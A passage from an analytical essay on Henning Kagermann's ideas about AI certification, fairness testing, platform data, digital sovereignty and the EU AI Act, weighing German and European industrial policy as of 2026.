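Beining argued that fairness has no fixed measure, unlike a sheet of A4 paper, whose size anybody can check with a ruler. Which values matter and what they mean depend on the social context and are never finally settled, so she doubted that engineers could turn them into clear requirements that hold everywhere. She also pointed out that companies dominate the writing of standards, because taking part requires money and technical knowledge that civil society often lacks.

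The algorithm for university places shows how serious this is. To check for discrimination, Heesen and colleagues would ask, among other things, whether predictions are "well calibrated", meaning that something the system gives a group an 80% chance of happens for about 80% of them. In an invented example, the system rates 70 of 100 applicants in group A as promising, and 30 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 80% of the applicants rated promising would complete the degree, and so would 20% of the rest.

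The system is perfectly calibrated, yet it turns away 6 of the 62 people in group A who would succeed (10%) and 14 of the 38 in group B (37%). An inspector can confirm all these numbers and still be unable to say whether the result is fair.

The white paper appeared a month after Beining's and does not cite her, so the platform's answer is only implicit. It proposes that society debate acceptable risks and the fair distribution of benefits, that citizens and interest groups be involved in certification, and that testers apply the result. This division of labour is reasonable, but it assumes the debate will produce something testers can use. Beining's objection succeeds against any certificate that declares a system "ethical", but it is much weaker against one that states which measure of fairness the system meets and who chose that measure.

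### MISSION KI and systems that change

Germany has since tried a voluntary approach. In November 2023 the government and acatech announced MISSION KI, an initiative acatech was building with 32 million euros of federal money. According to acatech's *Mission KI* (2023), six organisations, including the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the auditors PwC and the TÜV AI Lab, were to develop quality and testing standards as the basis for a German AI label.

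In *AI is the Key to European Competitiveness*, written while he was the minister responsible, Wissing describes the outcome as a voluntary minimum standard for AI below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. The ministry presented it at the 2024 Digital Summit and planned to test it next on applications already in use. Wissing expected it to increase users' trust and give companies that adopt it a competitive advantage. His account predates the results of those trials, so it shows what the government hoped for, but not whether the label works. Voluntary labels also tend to attract companies that were already careful.

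Whether anyone can certify a system that changes after release depends on how it changes. Certification is easier when the manufacturer develops and tests each update and sends it to every customer. This is Kagermann's procedure with a shorter interval, and testers still have a single version to examine. Wrobel, who heads Fraunhofer IAIS, mentioned such "structured updates" in acatech's *Certification of AI Systems* (2020) as one way to let learning continue during operation. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system also needs no new assessment for changes that its provider specified in the original assessment.

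For systems that learn continuously, Heesen and colleagues proposed regular recertification, like a car's inspection. Testers could "freeze" an old version and compare it with the current one. The interval between inspections could grow if no irregularities appear, or if the manufacturer proves that further learning cannot make the system less safe. Another option is to certify the development process. Such a certificate stays valid when the product changes, but it provides less information about what the product now does.

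Self-learning cars would take more work to test than the comparison with a car inspection suggests. If every car learns separately, testers have a million networks to examine instead of one, and each can change again after the test. The white paper would also allow less thorough tests the second time, perhaps using benchmarks that the manufacturer supplies. That is hard to justify for self-learning systems, because the second test is the first chance to discover what the system has learned in use. Beining suggested replacing the single inspection with permanent monitoring or something closer to a financial audit. For a car that learns on the road, monitoring would have to be fast enough to catch a dangerous habit before the car is next driven.

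## Rules, innovation and Europe's place in AI

Tests and certificates decide which learning systems reach customers. Kagermann also cared about who builds those systems, and he wanted Germany to lead. Kagermann set out the argument in his 2018 column for physicists:

1. Digital platforms and AI strengthen each other. Platforms supply the data from which AI learns, and AI makes that data more valuable.
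2. Germany leads the world in Industrie 4.0 and in "smart services", which companies build on data from connected products. If it wants growth, jobs and quality of life from them, it must lead in AI too.
3. Society must negotiate the social, ethical and legal questions, starting from how people use AI and what they gain from it.

The column fills a single page and offers little evidence for any of this. Kagermann's other texts supply some.

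### How data strengthens a platform

In *Die Smart Service Welt*, a lecture given in Mainz six days after the one to the Ethics Council, Kagermann (2017) described a network run by SAP, his former company, for "digital twins", or live digital copies, of machines such as pumps. The pump's manufacturer contributes drawings, manuals and training material. The mines and power companies that run the pumps report how they use them and when they break down, and suggest design changes.

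A learning system can use these reports to predict breakdowns. Better predictions attract more mines, whose pumps provide more data. But the gains get smaller as the network grows. The margin of error in an estimated failure rate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pumps, so a hundred times as many pumps make the estimate only about ten times as precise. A very large platform has its clearest advantage with rare faults, which may never appear in a small platform's data.

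Kagermann recognised that such markets tend towards concentration, and that platform operators have more power than traditional factory owners. An intermediary that collects data from many manufacturers can also take over their contact with customers. He therefore considered data sovereignty very important. By this he meant mainly that companies keep control of their know-how and property, whereas data protection usually refers to protecting people.

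He listed two remedies and a problem with each. Common interfaces and portable data let customers leave a platform, but also make it harder for platforms to differ. Neutrality rules stop an operator from favouring its own products, but he didn't know who would check this or how.

### Does an industrial leader have to lead in AI?

Kagermann's argument is weaker when it moves from industry to AI. German car makers led their market for decades while buying many of their microchips abroad. The chip shortage of early 2021 showed that this was risky, but the risk came from unreliable supply, and a country can secure its supply without leading in chipmaking.

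His best reason for wanting more than a supply of AI comes from a 2014 interview, *We are the first country to have a vision of the future*, in which he said that the most dynamic innovation happens where industries and fields of research meet. A manufacturer that buys AI as a finished part might then leave the most profitable work to somebody else. This is a good argument for excelling at combining AI with machines, but it doesn't show that Germany must also build the best AI models.

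In its 2016 interim report for the Hightech-Forum, the expert forum on autonomous systems expected that Germany could become the leading supplier of such systems, thanks to its AI research, sensors, lightweight robots and many specialised mid-sized firms. It also saw a need for action on machine learning, which turned out to be the technology that mattered most. Several of the forum's members were judging the prospects of their own industries, which is a reason to discount their optimism somewhat.

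### What he asked governments to do

In his 2017 slides, Kagermann recommended research programmes for the underlying technologies and more training in machine learning. He wanted a roadmap for technical standards, so that machines from different makers could work together and customers could take their data elsewhere. He also recommended that governments set out what the change would require of employment and training policy, adapt the rules on data protection and IT security, and start a long-term public dialogue early.

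"Adapt" can mean either tighten or relax, and the slide doesn't make clear which is meant. In the 2014 interview he had called for "security by design", or building security in from the start. He wanted legal certainty at international level as far as possible, defended nationally or in Europe where necessary, and he wanted users to decide what they reveal about themselves. None of this suggests that he saw rules mainly as an obstacle to innovation.

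The public dialogue was partly a way to win acceptance. The forum had said that autonomous systems could be introduced successfully only if everyone concerned was involved early, which assumes that the aim is to introduce them. Kagermann did accept that society might reject particular uses. But if the debate starts from benefit, participants have to settle whose benefit counts. A bank gains from an automatic credit rating in every case, but an applicant it wrongly rejects gains nothing and might prefer the debate to start from the harm.

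### Digital sovereignty in eight layers

In 2021 Kagermann extended the argument to Europe in *Digital Sovereignty*, written with Karl-Heinz Streibich, his successor at acatech, and Katrin Suder, a former state secretary in the German defence ministry. They defined digital sovereignty as the ability of individuals, businesses and governments to choose freely how they go digital and what they put first. For this, technology and data must be available even in a crisis, enough people must have the skills to evaluate and use them, and the European market must allow companies to grow.

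The authors concentrated on technology and data, which they divided into eight levels:

| Level | Examples | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Raw materials and intermediate products | Rare earths, process chemicals | Monitor supplies, find second sources, reuse more |
| 1. Components | Microchips, sensors | Specialise in chips for industry; consider a European-owned factory for them |
| 2. Communications infrastructure | Mobile networks, satellite navigation | Open interfaces between network parts from different makers |
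| 3. Infrastructure as a service | Rented computing power and storage | Make software portable between clouds; pool computing power for AI |
| 4. Platform as a service | Online tools for building and running applications | Create a shared platform for connected machines |
| 5. European data spaces | Shared data on transport or health | Start with a data space for mobility |
| 6. Software technology | Operating systems, office programs, AI | Use public purchasing and open-source software selectively |
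| 7. European system of laws and values | Cybersecurity, digital identity | Set common standards; strengthen encryption |

Dependence spreads upwards through the layers. A cloud company rents out computing power, which is much the same everywhere, and ties it to its own tools for building applications. Customers who use those tools can't easily leave, and their data stays with the company too. The authors proposed packing applications into "containers" that run on any cloud, which an open-source project by SAP and Deutsche Telekom makes possible. They also backed Gaia-X, a European project for a data infrastructure with common rules for all providers.

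They rejected protectionism and argued that American and Chinese cloud companies should be welcome if they met European standards on security, data protection and personality rights. One reason was that Europe could not replace these companies quickly, even if Gaia-X succeeded. But they also saw a danger in the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data that American companies store abroad. They recommended cooperation under European law while Europe built up its own services.

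AI appears at several levels rather than having its own. For industry, Kagermann and colleagues wanted control of "the entire AI production chain", from chips and data to software and sensors. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They thought self-sufficiency in raw materials was impossible and advised against trying to catch up with Taiwan and South Korea in the most advanced chips. Europe should instead hold things that others need, such as the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, on which the leading chip makers depend. Such mutual dependence is a more realistic goal than control of the whole chain, and it fits their definition better.

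The paper draws on interviews with 32 people. Most came from companies, including three from SAP, and none represented a trade union or a consumer organisation. That may be why much more of the paper is about a company's freedom to change supplier than about an employee's or a patient's freedom to refuse a system, although the definition covers both.

At least one proposal quickly became reality. The Mobility Data Space, where transport companies, car makers and public bodies can exchange data on terms each provider sets, began in 2021, and acatech counted it among the year's milestones. But sharing is voluntary, and Kagermann and colleagues admitted that years of effort to win commitments had not yet produced the desired results.

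### The AI Act, on which Kagermann has been silent

Kagermann and colleagues published their paper on 12 April 2021, nine days before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. A search by name found no later statement from him on the Act, general-purpose models or generative AI, so it is unclear whether he supports the Act.

His advice to start from use resembles the Act's basic method, which sets duties according to a system's purpose. The provider of a program that sorts job applications has strict duties, while the provider of a spam filter has hardly any. This method doesn't work for a language model that can do both. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) explains that the Act therefore grades general-purpose models by computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever people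 later use it for. It would have been hard to reach this rule in a debate that started from use.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit rating, were due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would postpone the high-risk duties until the necessary standards are ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for products. Recruitment systems already have to comply in December 2026 unless Parliament and the member states adopted the delay in time. The available evidence dates from early 2026 and does not show whether they did.

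Germany was still preparing its national law in February 2026, when the cabinet adopted a draft. In DIHK's *Cabinet Decision on the EU AI Regulation* (2026), Dirk Binding of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry approved of the draft's aim to keep bureaucracy low, and asked for legal certainty and for authorities to use their discretion to speed up innovation. These requests can conflict, because a company can't always predict how an authority will use its discretion.

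Late standards are a large part of the problem. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* covers their complexity, their timing and who is represented when experts write them. Kagermann called for a standards roadmap in 2017, but he wanted it to make systems compatible and data portable, which does not necessarily make systems safe.

### Can trustworthiness be a competitive advantage?

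Kagermann and his co-authors hoped that rules would help European companies. They argued that products could have a competitive advantage if engineers built European values into them from the start ("value by design"). In their 2023 article *Trustworthy AI*, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Thorben Krokowski treated the term as a promise made by German and European innovation policy, and asked how far it could stand for a separate European path in AI.

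The AI Act gives European firms no lead within the European Union because it binds everyone who sells there. An American company that complies is as trustworthy in law as a German one. The rules are still useful in Europe because they remove an advantage that careless competitors would otherwise have. Outside Europe, the extra care pays only if customers value it enough to cover its cost. Hospitals and aircraft makers may well do so, but buyers of cheap writing assistants probably won't.

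Christian Klein, the head of SAP, and Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, thought the rules were already doing harm. In 2025 they called for a revision of the AI Act, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. Another 46 European chief executives had asked for a two-year delay. Busch refused to sign a letter calling for postponement because he thought it did not go far enough. He said that Europe had a wealth of data it could not yet use, and that it did not lack access to computing capacity. Both men wanted Europe to reform its data rules before it invested in data centres.

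They agreed with Kagermann that industrial data is Europe's great asset, but their complaint casts doubt on another part of his argument. If companies still could not use this data in 2025, platforms and AI had not strengthened each other much in European industry. Law is only one possible cause. In 2021 Kagermann and colleagues had also blamed missing standards and companies' unwillingness to share data, and a revised AI Act would not fix either problem.

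Busch also called the Data Act "toxic" for digital business models. This European law, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines access to the data the machines produce and makes it easier to change cloud provider. For example, it lets a mine pass its pump's data to an independent repair firm. The pump's manufacturer then loses an exclusive source of income, so it is unsurprising that Busch, who heads a large machine maker, objects. Portability was one of Kagermann's remedies for dependence on platforms. But when he spoke of data sovereignty, he did not say whether it should belong to the maker or the user of a machine, which is largely what the dispute over the Data Act is about.

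### Industrial strength and American models

In 2021 Kagermann and colleagues conceded the consumer market to the United States and China, but considered the race for industry still open. They advised Europe to skip technologies in which it was behind and invest in the next generation. In computing, they named edge computing, which processes data close to the machine, and quantum computing. This strategy is sound only if Europe can predict what the next generation will be, and they did not discuss large language models, although OpenAI had presented GPT-3 the year before.

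By late 2026 the strongest models come from American companies, and the best models that anyone can download and run come from China. This weakens the case for a European lead based on industrial data. A general model trained on vast amounts of text and code needs far fewer examples to learn a new task, so a rival with little experience of pumps can catch up faster than it could in 2017. Some data remains hard to replace, such as records of a particular pump's vibrations in the hours before it fails. European manufacturers, or at least their customers, have that kind of data.

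A German pump maker can therefore rent an American model, add its own data and sell a very good maintenance service. By the 2021 definition it has some sovereignty, since it can choose among several suppliers. But those suppliers all operate under the same government, and a single export restriction could cut the company off from all of them. A downloaded Chinese model would keep running on the company's own servers, but there would be no guarantee of a newer version. Europe's industrial focus has proved a sound plan for using AI, but it has not secured the guaranteed access in a crisis that Kagermann and his co-authors named as their first requirement.
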